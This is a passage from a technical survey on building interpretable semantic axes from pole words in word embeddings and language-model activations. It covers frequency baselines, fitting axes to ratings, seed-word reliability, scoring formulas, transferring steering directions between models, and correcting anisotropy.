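When testing single beliefs, Joseph and Morgan used the best method for each dimension and correctly ranked a given identity against an average of 75% of the identities that clearly differed from it in the survey. Accuracy was almost perfect at the extremes and much more erratic near the middle. The embeddings correctly placed "thug" and "criminal" by how likely people thought such a person was to be black, but misplaced "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan couldn't explain why.

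Limited variation can't explain all of Grand and colleagues' results, however. Animals differ greatly in weight, but the weight axis still failed to match human ratings.

### How much an axis adds to word frequency

Word frequency is a stronger baseline than guessing because it contains some information. Rare words tend to be more formal, for instance. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) reanalysed the object ratings of Grand and colleagues with frequency as a baseline. Ranking words by frequency alone ordered 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 49% for random scores. Axes from pole words in GloVe ordered 64% correctly, only six points more than frequency.

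Vectors from two language models did no better. Erk and Apidianaki ran each word through BERT and RoBERTa in many sentences and averaged the activations into one vector per word. Pole-word axes got 64% in BERT and 57% in RoBERTa, which is slightly below the frequency baseline. They used only the top four layers of each model, and other layers might have done better.

Accuracy varied widely around the averages. In GloVe, it ranged from 46% for the speed of sports to 87% for the gender of names. It was also near chance for the cost of clothing and the intelligence of animals (both 48%), but reached 70% for the danger of animals. In one test with 13 animals, the size axis ranked "ant" as the third largest, behind "whale" and "mammoth" and ahead of "seal".

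Axes for style did better. For complexity, pole words scored 74% in GloVe, compared with 65% for word frequency, and for formality they scored 73%, compared with 63%. Even for these axes, word frequency alone can produce much of the apparent success.

### Fitting an axis to ratings

Since human ratings exist for these properties, it seems natural to use some of them to improve the axis. Erk and Apidianaki looked for a direction f on which each word's score matches its rating. For a word with vector w and rating y, they wanted

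w · f = c·y + b

where c and b convert between the two scales. The fitting procedure adjusts f to make the squared errors as small as possible. They tested each axis on words left out of the fitting, and tried several ways of adding the pole words:

| Information used | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole words only | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Ratings only | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| Ratings, with pole words as extra items with extreme ratings | 53% | 52% | 51% |
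| Ratings, with a penalty for departing from the pole-word axis | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Ratings with both additions | 80% | 71% | 69% |

Axes fitted to ratings alone did barely better than chance, although they matched their training ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki then shuffled the ratings, so that a butterfly might get the tiger's danger score, for example, and the axes fitted the shuffled ratings perfectly too.

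A direction fitted to human ratings can overfit because it has more adjustable numbers than there are training words. In GloVe, a direction has 300 adjustable numbers, while a category of 50 words leaves 40 for training when the researchers hold out a fifth. Each training word gives one equation. Unless the word vectors happen to be redundant, 40 equations in 300 unknowns have infinitely many exact solutions, whatever the ratings are. Nearly all of these solutions give meaningless scores to new words.

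The pole words help by narrowing the choice among the many directions that fit the ratings. The penalty grows with the angle between the fitted axis and the pole-word axis, so the procedure favours a direction close to "dangerous minus safe". The settings that worked best gave the ratings little weight relative to this penalty.

The jump from 64% to 80% overstates the improvement, though, because of how Erk and Apidianaki counted pairs. To get more comparisons out of small datasets, they compared each held-out word with the training words as well as with other held-out words. In a category of 50 words, that makes 45 pairs of two held-out words and 400 pairs of a held-out word and a training word. The fitted axis already puts the training words in nearly the right order, so in those 400 pairs only the held-out word can be out of place.

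An axis that orders its training words perfectly but puts every new word exactly in the middle has no information about the new words. It still gets 75% of these 400 comparisons with training words right, because it errs only when the training word falls between the middle and the new word's true rank, which on average happens for a quarter of the list. If it guesses on the other 45 comparisons, it gets about 72% right overall. The 80% should therefore be compared with 72%. The pole-word axis isn't fitted to any ratings, so its baseline is 50%.

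The axis fitted to ratings alone scored only 54% because it placed new words far outside the range of the training words. On GloVe, its squared error was typically 113, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The combined method had an error of 0.7, a little better than predicting the average.

Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, repeated the comparison using GloVe vectors from a different body of text, and scored word pairs both with and without the training words. For pairs of two new words, the combined method ordered 70.1% correctly, compared with 62.9% for pole words alone. With the training words included, the figures were 77.9% and 63.1%. Adding ratings therefore improves the ordering of unseen words by about seven points, roughly half the gain measured when training words are included.

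### Ratings without pole words

Neu and colleagues also proposed an axis that needs no pole words. Instead of matching each rating, it only has to put the training words in the right order. For each pair in which people rated b clearly higher than a, the procedure adds the penalty

max(0, d − score(b) + score(a))

where d is a small margin, equal to a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation. The penalty disappears once b scores higher than a by at least d. On the object ratings, this axis got 70.3% of pairs of new words right, about the same as the combined method.

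It is not obvious why ranking should overfit less. An axis that matches 40 shuffled ratings exactly also puts them in the shuffled order, so the ranking task also has infinitely many perfect but useless solutions. Neu and colleagues don't explain why the procedure finds a better one, but the formulas suggest two reasons.

If the earlier method can adjust c and b along with the axis, it can remove all error by shrinking everything to zero. The ranking method can't do this, since an axis of zero length incurs the penalty d on every pair. When a pair is in the wrong order or too close together, the ranking method's training step adds a multiple of the vector b − a to the axis. If training starts near zero, the resulting axis is a weighted sum of differences such as "tiger" minus "butterfly". This is close to the pair-based method for building a semantic axis, with rated words as the pole words.

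A larger dataset also suggests that the fitting method matters, not only the number of dimensions. Neu and colleagues used ratings of 1,200 nouns on six properties related to being animate, such as being alive and having goals. Training on four-fifths of the nouns gives 960 equations in 300 unknowns, which is too many equations to fit arbitrary ratings exactly. The ranking axes correlated with held-out ratings at 0.79 on average. Axes fitted to the ratings' values, again without pole words, correlated at only 0.05. With so many ratings, the low correlation probably comes from the fitting procedure or its settings, which Neu and colleagues carried over from the smaller dataset.

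One apparent exception is almost certainly a misprint. For the ability to think, Neu and colleagues list a correlation of 0.02 for the ranking axis and 0.81 for the older method, but the averages they report for the two methods match the results for individual properties only if these two entries are swapped.

It is still unclear how many ratings a good axis needs, or how well it works on words unlike those it was fitted to. Neu and colleagues applied their noun axes to verbs and compared the scores with ratings of how actively or intentionally people do what each verb describes. The axis for having goals matched best, with a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.80 on held-out nouns. Some of the drop is because the noun and verb raters answered different questions. Words with more than one use also cause problems. The ten highest-scoring verbs on the axis for being alive included "rat" and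 "marshal", which are also nouns.

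## Why does an axis change when its pole words change?

Several lists of words may seem equally good at representing the same pole, so the choice between them is partly arbitrary. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested how much this choice matters ("seed" is another name for a pole word). They imagined a scholar asking whether online reviews of history books and biographies portray women more negatively than reviews of romance novels. They trained a separate embedding on each kind of review, then measured how similar each of six lists of female words from earlier papers was to an average of unpleasant words.

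All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but their results for the history and biography reviews varied widely. Some showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which earlier paper the list came from.

Some of this variation reflects real differences between the word lists. One list includes "sister", "woman" and "girl", another "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third "baker", "nanny" and "socialite". The third list consists of stereotypes about women rather than words for women, so we shouldn't expect it to be exactly as close to unpleasantness as the first.

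Antoniak and Mimno had not released their code, so van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, wrote their own to repeat the experiment. They also found large differences between the lists. However, they averaged each word's vectors over 20 separately trained models, whose coordinates do not necessarily match. Using the same random seed each time may have kept the models roughly aligned, but this part of the reproduction is still weaker evidence than the rest.

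### Opposites that lie close together

Opposites are hard to use as poles because they occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, give the example of poverty and wealth, which lie fairly close together because people use words such as "money" when they discuss either. Subtracting one pole from the other removes what they have in common, but the difference that remains may be small compared with differences specific to the words chosen.

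Suppose the true averages of the two poles are a distance D apart, and a typical pole word lies a distance s from its own pole's average. If researchers pick n words at random for each pole, the cosine similarity between their axis and the true one is about

1 / √(1 + 2s²/(nD²))

The earlier formula for journals is the special case where s equals D. For opposites, s may well be larger than D. If s is twice D, three words per pole give a similarity of 0.52 and ten give 0.75. In that case, two researchers who independently picked three words per pole would get axes with a similarity of only 0.27 to each other.

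Matched words do better than this, because "uncle" and "aunt" share most of their quirks and the subtraction removes those too.

Adding words to only one pole has limited value. If the poles have n₁ and n₂ words, the 2/n in the formula becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so adding any number of words to one pole at most halves that term. One pole's words may also be more informative than the other's. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race axes, questions the usual assumption that both poles are equally informative.

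Antoniak and Mimno built artificial word sets, each from a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired the sets. For each pair of sets, they measured how much of the variation in the differences between paired words lay along a single direction. This share tended to be smaller when the two sets were more similar (correlation −0.67).

### Words with several senses

"Hard" can mean firm, difficult or rigorous. Its single vector in a word embedding is roughly a blend of these senses, weighted by how often each one occurs. The vector for "soft" also blends several senses, such as yielding, gentle and quiet. An axis from "soft" to "hard" may therefore run partly from gentle to difficult, and replacing "hard" with "solid" would change the mix of senses.

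Adding pole words helps only if their unwanted senses differ. "Firm" can also mean a company and "solid" can also mean dependable, and averaging the two words dilutes both of those senses. But "hard" and "tough" can both mean difficult, so their average keeps that sense.

Adding the nearest neighbours of a pole's words to the pole, as An and colleagues did, may move it further from its intended meaning. If a body of text mostly uses "hard" to mean difficult, the neighbours of "hard" will be other words for difficulty.

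Retraining the embedding will not reveal this problem, because the same text produces much the same blend of a word's senses each time. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, found that a word's number of dictionary senses had almost no effect on how consistent its gender scores were between training runs.

### How well do published word sets separate?

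Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of pole words from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which had reused sets from earlier work. To test a pair of sets, they built an axis from it and ranked every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to that axis. They then compared the average ranks of the two sets, R₁ and R₂:

coherence = |R₁ − R₂|

They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the two sets lie far apart in the ranking, with much of the vocabulary between them. These are some of the scores in an embedding of Wikipedia articles:

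| Poles | Some of the words | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | executive, management / home, parents | 0.933 |
| Female and male | sister, mother / brother, father | 0.909 |
| Female and male | countrywoman, witches / countryman, wizards | 0.375 |
| Asian and Chinese names | cho, wong / chung, liu, wong | 0.110 |
| Black and white names | harris, robinson / harris, nelson, robinson | 0.050 |

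The bottom two pairs score badly because their sets overlap. A shared word has the same rank in both sets, so it brings the two average ranks closer. If two sets of equal size share half their words, their average ranks can differ by at most half the vocabulary. The sets with "countrywoman" and "countryman" probably score badly because they include rare words such as "sororal", which the embedding had few examples to learn from.

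A low coherence score is a good reason to reject a pair of word sets, but a high score shows only that the sets are different, because the same words define the axis and test it. Among the artificial sets, "mile", "yards" and "feet" against "example", "instance" and "purposes" scored 1.000 after rounding, though they are not opposites. The leave-one-out check of Lucy and colleagues is stricter, because the word being tested is not used to build the axis.

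Van der Togt and colleagues got almost the same coherence results as Antoniak and Mimno, even though they could not match the reported vocabulary sizes.

### Word frequency

Scores can also depend on how common the pole words are, and some scoring formulas are worse than others in this respect. A popular one comes from the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to look for human-like biases in embeddings. With one word per pole, it gives a word w the score

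cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

where m and f could be the vectors for "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that WEAT has theoretical flaws that make it overestimate associations. They also showed, as Antoniak and Mimno summarise, that it needs paired pole words of similar frequency.

The frequency of the pole words can affect a score because, as Du and colleagues note, frequent words tend to have shorter vectors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that w has a dot product of 3 with both m and f, so it is equally associated with the two. If w and m have length 2 and f has length 3, the cosines are 3/4 and 3/6, and w scores 0.25 towards "man" only because m is shorter than f. A neutral word like this one will therefore lean towards the more common pole word.

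Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed an alternative called the relational inner product association, or RIPA. With one pair of pole words, it is

w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

In the example, the numerator is 3 − 3, so the score is zero. Under the idealised conditions described earlier for word2vec, the numerator is the logarithm of how many times more often w occurs near "man" than near "woman", adjusted for how common each word is. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, described RIPA as more theoretically robust but used WEAT because it was the most common measure.

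No scoring formula can make up for a lack of data. Suppose "man" and "woman" are equally common, and w occurs three times near "man" and once near "woman". The logarithm of the ratio is ln 3, or about 1.1, but with so few examples its standard error is about 1.2, larger than the score. With 300 and 100 occurrences, the score is the same and the standard error is a tenth as large.

Even capitalisation can matter, because "Nurse" and "nurse" may have separate vectors learned from different sentences. In *Robustness and reliability of gender bias assessment in word embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found that gender scores could change in size and even direction when they used a different form of a word or a different gender pair.

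### How the words are paired

How the pole words are paired matters a lot when the axis is computed with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction that captures most of the variation in the differences within pairs. Pairing has no effect on the other common method, a plain average of those differences.

Let g be the step from male to female, and p the step from a noun to a pronoun, at a right angle to g. In an ideal embedding, "woman − man" and "she − he" are both equal to g. If someone swaps the partners, the differences become

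she − man = g + p
woman − he = g − p

Their average is still g. PCA, however, looks for the direction u that makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible, and that sum is

(u · (g + p))² + (u · (g − p))² = 2(u · g)² + 2(u · p)²

Squaring stops the two p terms from cancelling, so the resulting axis follows the longer of g, the gender difference, and p, the difference between nouns and pronouns. If p is longer, the "gender" axis would separate nouns from pronouns.

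In an embedding of *New York Times* articles, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction for matched gender pairs, but not after they shuffled which words were paired. When van der Togt and colleagues repeated this, "she" and "his" were on the same side of the shuffled axis.

For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling made the main direction capture more of the variation. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because shuffling may just have added a large component like p.

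Stoltz and colleagues say that averaging pairs, averaging poles and PCA will probably give similar results. Algebraically, this seems true for well-matched pairs but not for arbitrary ones.

Even good pairing leaves in some things unrelated to gender. The words at the male end of Antoniak and Mimno's axis included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. The articles came from eleven weeks in spring 2016, during the baseball season. The reproduction also found baseball words on the axis.

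### Training runs, scoring formulas and word lists

Du and colleagues measured three kinds of reliability separately. They trained 32 word2vec and 32 GloVe embeddings on each of three text sources (Wikipedia and two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history). Within each set of 32, only the random seed differed. They scored words for gender using three formulas and 23 word pairs, such as "father" and "mother".

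The intraclass correlation measured agreement between training runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Most words and most gender pairs scored above 0.6 with every formula. Rare words scored lower. In one set of embeddings, only about one in 10,000 common words scored below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 across the whole vocabulary.

The three scoring formulas were a WEAT-style difference of cosines, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Agreement between them was mostly low by the same kind of measure, and Du and colleagues conclude that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias.

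That conclusion seems too strong, because word scores from different formulas had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Differences in scale may explain part of the discrepancy. If one formula always gave scores ten times as large as another's, their ordinary correlation would be 1 but their intraclass correlation would be only 0.20. It is therefore safer to compare how the formulas rank words than to compare the sizes of their scores.

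Du and colleagues measured agreement between word choices with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. For n items with similar variances and an average correlation r between them, it is

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Alpha was generally at least 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency, for the 23 gender pairs and for most lists of words about topics such as family.

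But alpha rises with the number of items, so this is weak evidence about any single pair. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between pairs is only 0.09. At that correlation, three pairs would have an alpha of about 0.23. The full set can therefore be fairly dependable even if small sets drawn from it disagree, which fits what Antoniak and Mimno found.

Consistency also depended on the text. A list of mathematical words was consistent in the science forum but much less so in the history forum, so a list that works in one body of text still needs checking in another.

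### What helps, and by how much

Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace where their pole words came from, check the words' frequency, part of speech, similarity and pairing, and publish the full lists with reasons for the choices. The most important step is to repeat the analysis with other lists. This shows whether a conclusion depends on the list, though it doesn't make any one axis better. In the book-review example, it would have stopped the scholar from trusting a difference that appears with only some lists.

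Adding pole words should help most when there are few to begin with. In the earlier example, where words are scattered twice as widely as the poles are separated, going from three to ten words per pole raises the similarity to the true axis from 0.52 to 0.75. Going from ten to twenty raises it only to 0.85. Antoniak and Mimno note that *The Geometry of Culture* found small improvements in practice from adding pairs. Real pole words often share unwanted meanings, which averaging cannot remove.

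Averaging scores over several training runs removes much of the variation caused by the random seed. If a single run has a reliability of 0.6, the formula for alpha gives about 0.88 for the average of five runs. Du and colleagues also found that singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" gave more repeatable scores than plural ones. The choice of scoring formula explained only 0.4% of the variation in how repeatable words' scores were, so switching from WEAT to RIPA may remove a bias but will not make scores noticeably more repeatable.

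Researchers can also test a list before using it. Boutyline and Johnston compared several such tests in *Forging Better Axes* (2023) and favoured PairDir, which measures whether the differences between paired words are close to parallel. According to the documentation for *test_anchors*, an R function that computes PairDir, they found that it "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". PairDir may still miss a mistake that all the pairs share. If every pair in a list meant to measure firmness runs from gentle to difficult, the differences will be close to parallel, but the axis will not measure firmness.

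PairDir needs two poles whose words can be compared pair by pair. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), by Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, proposes a test that also works for a concept with a single pole. The test starts with artificial documents made only of pole words, gradually replaces those words with others, and measures how quickly the documents' similarity to the concept falls. For example, if the similarity drops from 0.6 to 0.1 as the share of pole words goes from 100% to zero, the slope is 0.5. A flat slope means the pole words are hardly any closer to the concept than unrelated words.

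The pole words also define the concept in this test, so a steep slope cannot show that those words have the intended meaning. Taylor and colleagues therefore checked the measure against dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowd workers, and against social media posts that experts had labelled.

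## What changes when the method is applied to a language model's activations?

Choosing pole words is as hard with a language model's activations as with a word embedding. Activations add another difficulty, because a word has a different vector for every layer, position and text instead of just one. These vectors also share some awkward features that word embeddings mostly lack. Someone with a well-tested axis from a word embedding might therefore prefer to reuse it instead of building a new one.

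### Translating an axis or rebuilding it

Separately trained spaces have unrelated coordinates, so an axis can move between them only through a map. One way to fit a map is to take words that have vectors in both spaces and find the matrix W and the shift b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is word i's vector in the old space and yᵢ is its vector in the new one.

Let h and s be the averages of the hard and soft pole words in the old space. The map sends them to W h + b and W s + b, and

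(W h + b) − (W s + b) = W (h − s)

Translating the axis therefore gives the same result as translating the two poles and subtracting them in the new space. The map gives only an estimate of where the pole words lie in that space, and anyone who can run the new model can get the words' actual vectors.

The rebuilt and translated axes differ only by the map's errors. If yᵢ = W xᵢ + b + eᵢ, then

rebuilt axis = translated axis + average(e for hard words) − average(e for soft words)

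If the map fits the pole words perfectly, the two axes are identical. Otherwise, the translated axis leaves out everything about the pole words that the map can't predict from the old space. Some of that is noise, but some may be what the new model has learned about hardness.

Fitting a map also takes many shared words. If word vectors have 300 numbers, the map has 301 unknowns for each coordinate of the new space, so a map fitted to 200 words can match all of them and still misplace every word outside that set. The axes fitted to human ratings alone failed for the same reason.

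Translating an axis is mainly useful when the data behind it has no equivalent in the new space. For example, an axis from an embedding of 1950s books can't be rebuilt from a modern model's vectors for the same pole words, because those vectors reflect modern usage.

### Moving directions between language models

Another possible use is to avoid collecting labelled examples for every new model. Kim and Han (2026) tried this with five models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma) in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They ran the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through each model and recorded the last token's activation at one layer. They then subtracted the anchors' average activation and scaled each result to length one.

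A direction in any of the models can then be described by 300 numbers, its cosine similarities with the anchors. These lists can be compared across models, even though the length of the activations varies from 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. To move a direction into a new model, Kim and Han averaged its lists from the other models and used the averages as weights in a sum of the new model's anchor vectors.

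One study tested ten directions, such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, each calculated as the difference between mean activations on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. The lists for the same direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Gemma's similarity to the others was fairly high for mathematics (about 0.62) but slightly negative for factual and scientific questions.

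The transferred directions also steered Mistral, but less strongly than directions built from Mistral's own activations. The table shows how much each behaviour changed when the strength of the added vector increased from −5 to +5.

| Behaviour | Moved direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Positive sentiment, from 0 to 1 | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
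| Probability of anger minus probability of joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

On two other collections of requests, the moved refusal direction came closer to the native one (+0.43 against +0.44, and +0.46 against +0.55). Steering Mistral along the moved mathematics direction only did damage, reducing its accuracy on word problems from 64% to below 10% at both +5 and −5. Steering along Mistral's own mathematics direction did the same.

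The figure of 0.79 probably overstates the agreement between models somewhat. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, and for some concepts they took the positive and negative prompts from different datasets. Their toxicity direction, for example, runs from news articles to toxic online comments. Models could agree on that direction because they all distinguish comments from news.

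### Which layer, which token and which prompt

Applying the method to a language model requires choosing a layer, which isn't necessary with a word embedding. Kim and Han tested a classifier that sorted prompts by concept, using the same relative depth in every model. It was right 55% of the time an eighth of the way through the models, 74% at five eighths and 70% at seven eighths. The middle layers are a reasonable place to start, but the best layer varies between models and tasks.

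An older experiment helps explain why the last layers can be worse. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) placed words in several kinds of sentence and scored each word's vector in GPT-2, a 2019 model, by how much closer it was to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then compared the scores with human ratings. In layer 8 of 12, the correlation hardly depended on the kind of sentence. By layer 11, it was still 0.76 when the word followed the neutral phrase "This is", but only 0.55 when the sentence clashed with the word, as in "It is very pleasant to think of murder". By that layer, the earlier words in the sentence had moved the vector for "murder" somewhat closer to the pleasant words.

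In the top layer, the correlation fell to 0.32 even in the neutral sentence. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, so its last layers contain more information about the next word and less about the current one.

Token position matters because most current language models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only the text up to that point. In "We will not finish the chapter tonight", a direction for negation could be computed from the activation at "finish", right after "not", or at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tried both positions at many layers. They picked the best combination on one set of English sentences, kept it for French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and measured the results on sentences they hadn't used for choosing. This avoids most of the inflation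 that comes from choosing a layer and reporting its score on the same data.

The activations for both poles also need to come from the same position in the text, or the axis may measure position. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that in most layers of GPT-2, the activations of first tokens from different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens elsewhere, the average was 0.62. Feeding GPT-2 the pole words without a prompt will therefore give nearly the same direction for every word.

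The wording of the prompt is the least studied of these choices, though it sometimes matters little. When Nguyen and colleagues extracted their directions from translation requests, changing the target language barely changed the directions.

### Getting one vector for one word

A simple protocol comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who needed vectors for 50 words to add to the activations of Claude, the language model of the company Anthropic. The user's message is "Tell me about" followed by the word. Lindsey recorded the activation at the colon just before the model's reply, did the same for 100 baseline words, and subtracted their average:

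v(word) = a(word) − average of a over the baseline words

The prompts differ only in the word, so the subtraction removes what they have in common. Lindsey reports that this subtraction was simple and effective across models.

The baseline makes no difference to an axis between two such words, because it cancels:

v(hard) − v(soft) = a(hard) − a(soft)

The choice of baseline words affects single vectors and the scores of items. Nearly all of Lindsey's baseline words are nouns, such as "gondolas" and "vinegar", so a vector for the adjective "soft" would also include whatever distinguishes adjectives from nouns. A list of adjectives would be a better baseline for "soft".

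It is also unclear whether the activation at the colon represents the word's meaning. The model predicts the start of a reply at that position, so the vector for "bread" may partly reflect how replies about bread begin.

The vectors do at least represent the right topic. When Lindsey added them strongly enough, they influenced what the model wrote. Lindsey also asked models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, noticed it and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vectors may also have worked in some of the other trials. In one trial with "ocean", the model wrote that it noticed no injected thought and then described a calm ocean.

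The method also requires a decision about how to handle words that the model splits into several tokens. GPT-2 splits 5,494 of 13,915 words with human ratings. Wolfe and Caliskan found that in the model's initial layer, pleasantness scores for unsplit words had a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings. For split words, the correlation peaked at 0.46, in layer 8. The last token's activation gave better scores than the average over all the word's tokens, as one would expect if only the last token's activation can reflect the whole word. Split words are also rarer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity. It seems safest to choose pole words that are single tokens.

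One can also average a word's activations over many sentences, which gives a steadier vector but loses a lot of information. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, estimated that a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variation in a typical word's activations, in every layer of the three models studied. This estimate corrects for what all words' activations have in common. The variation isn't mainly due to words having several dictionary senses, since "the", "of" and "to" varied more than most words.

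### The offset that all words share

The activation vectors of different words have a large component in common. Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in different sentences, which would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average of only about 0.1 for word2vec and GloVe.

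Newer models have the same problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) lists averages from 0.86 to 0.99 for six models, including 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

To see what this does to an axis, write each activation as x = m + r, where m is the average of all activations and r is what is particular to this one. As in the worked example with granite and toast, subtracting the poles removes m from the axis but not from the items, where it shifts every dot product equally and distorts the cosines. When m is much longer than r, the cosine between an item and an axis a of length one is approximately

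cos(x, a) ≈ c + r · (a − c m̂) / ‖m‖

where m̂ is m scaled to length one and c is the cosine between m and the axis. Every item gets roughly the score c, and the differences between items shrink as m grows. These differences also ignore any part of the axis that lies along m, because subtracting c m̂ removes it.

For example, suppose m has length 100 and c is 0.3, and two words lie 2 units from the average in opposite directions along the axis. Their cosines are 0.318 and 0.282, so both look moderately hard, even though one is hard and the other is equally soft. If we subtract m first, their cosines become 1 and −1.

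### A few very large dimensions

Subtracting the average is often not enough, because a few dimensions can also vary far more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into the contributions of single dimensions,

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and averaged these over random pairs of tokens. In the two layers of XLNet, another 2019 model, where random tokens were most similar, one dimension out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, that dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a spread of 0.77. After they removed it, the cosines between pairs of tokens had almost nothing to do with what they had been before.

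Setting these dimensions to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the probabilities for the next word. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so cosine similarity in those layers mostly reflected punctuation and position.

The largest activations vary widely in size between modern models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they are around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only reach 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

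Figures from Holmström and colleagues show that a large offset and a large variance in a few directions are separate problems. Random activations have an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but it takes 3,477 principal components to account for 98% of the variance in OPT and only two in Qwen. Subtracting the average should therefore fix most of the problem in OPT, but in Qwen two directions would still account for nearly all the variance.

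These directions can distort the axis as well as the scores. When we average randomly chosen texts at each pole, the random error in the difference between the averages is spread across directions in the same proportions as the variation in the texts. In Qwen, about 98% of the expected squared error in any such axis would therefore lie along those two directions. Axes for two unrelated concepts could look very similar, or opposite, just because both contain this error. Matched prompts help by removing much of the variation before averaging.

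Rounding can make the problem worse. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers near 8,000 are 32 apart. Rounding a value of that size can therefore change it by up to 16, about half the largest activation in Llama-3-8B.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the pattern of similarities between emotion vectors in 12 models. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.25 with each of the others. The study attributes these low correlations to rounding and tokenisation noise in cosines that contain very little signal, rather than to a difference in how the model represents emotions. Similar noise may have affected the Gemma results of Kim and Han, who used the older Gemma 2 and subtracted the average but didn't rescale the dimensions. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the mathematics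 direction transferred fairly well.

### Removing the large dimensions

The simplest remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each dimension's average μᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human judgements of how similar pairs of words are. Standardising the activations improved the match in every layer except the early ones of BERT, and worked better than the alternatives. Subtracting the average alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

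Another remedy is to subtract the average and delete the largest principal components. In GPT-2's top layer, Wolfe and Caliskan raised the correlation with pleasantness ratings from 0.32 to 0.76 by deleting eight of them. So the activations already contained the information about pleasantness, but the deleted components had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

The deleted components also carry information about grammar. Wolfe and Caliskan used the top components of a word's activation to predict the next word's part of speech, and eight of them did slightly better than the rest of the activation. Deleting them makes sense for an axis that measures the meaning of single words, but it could ruin an axis for grammar.

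Standardising affects measuring and steering differently. If aᵢ is the difference between the pole averages in the original units, the standardised axis is aᵢ/σᵢ, and an item's dot product with it is

Σᵢ aᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ²

Standardising gives much less weight to dimensions that vary a lot. But steering with the standardised axis requires converting it back to the original units by multiplying by σᵢ, which gives aᵢ again, so the large dimensions are still in the steering vector.

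### Choosing sentences for the pole words

Lucy and colleagues combined standardisation with a more careful choice of sentences. They took the pole words for their 723 axes from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and links opposites. Each pole had at least three adjectives, with an average of 9.6. They collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective and represented each word by its activations in the last four layers of BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions.

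The plain version averaged 100 randomly chosen activations for each pole. This is a problem because many sentences suit either pole. "The bed was soft", for example, would make just as much sense with "hard". In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) found that opposites are about as similar to each other as synonyms are in word2vec, GloVe and newer embeddings from OpenAI.

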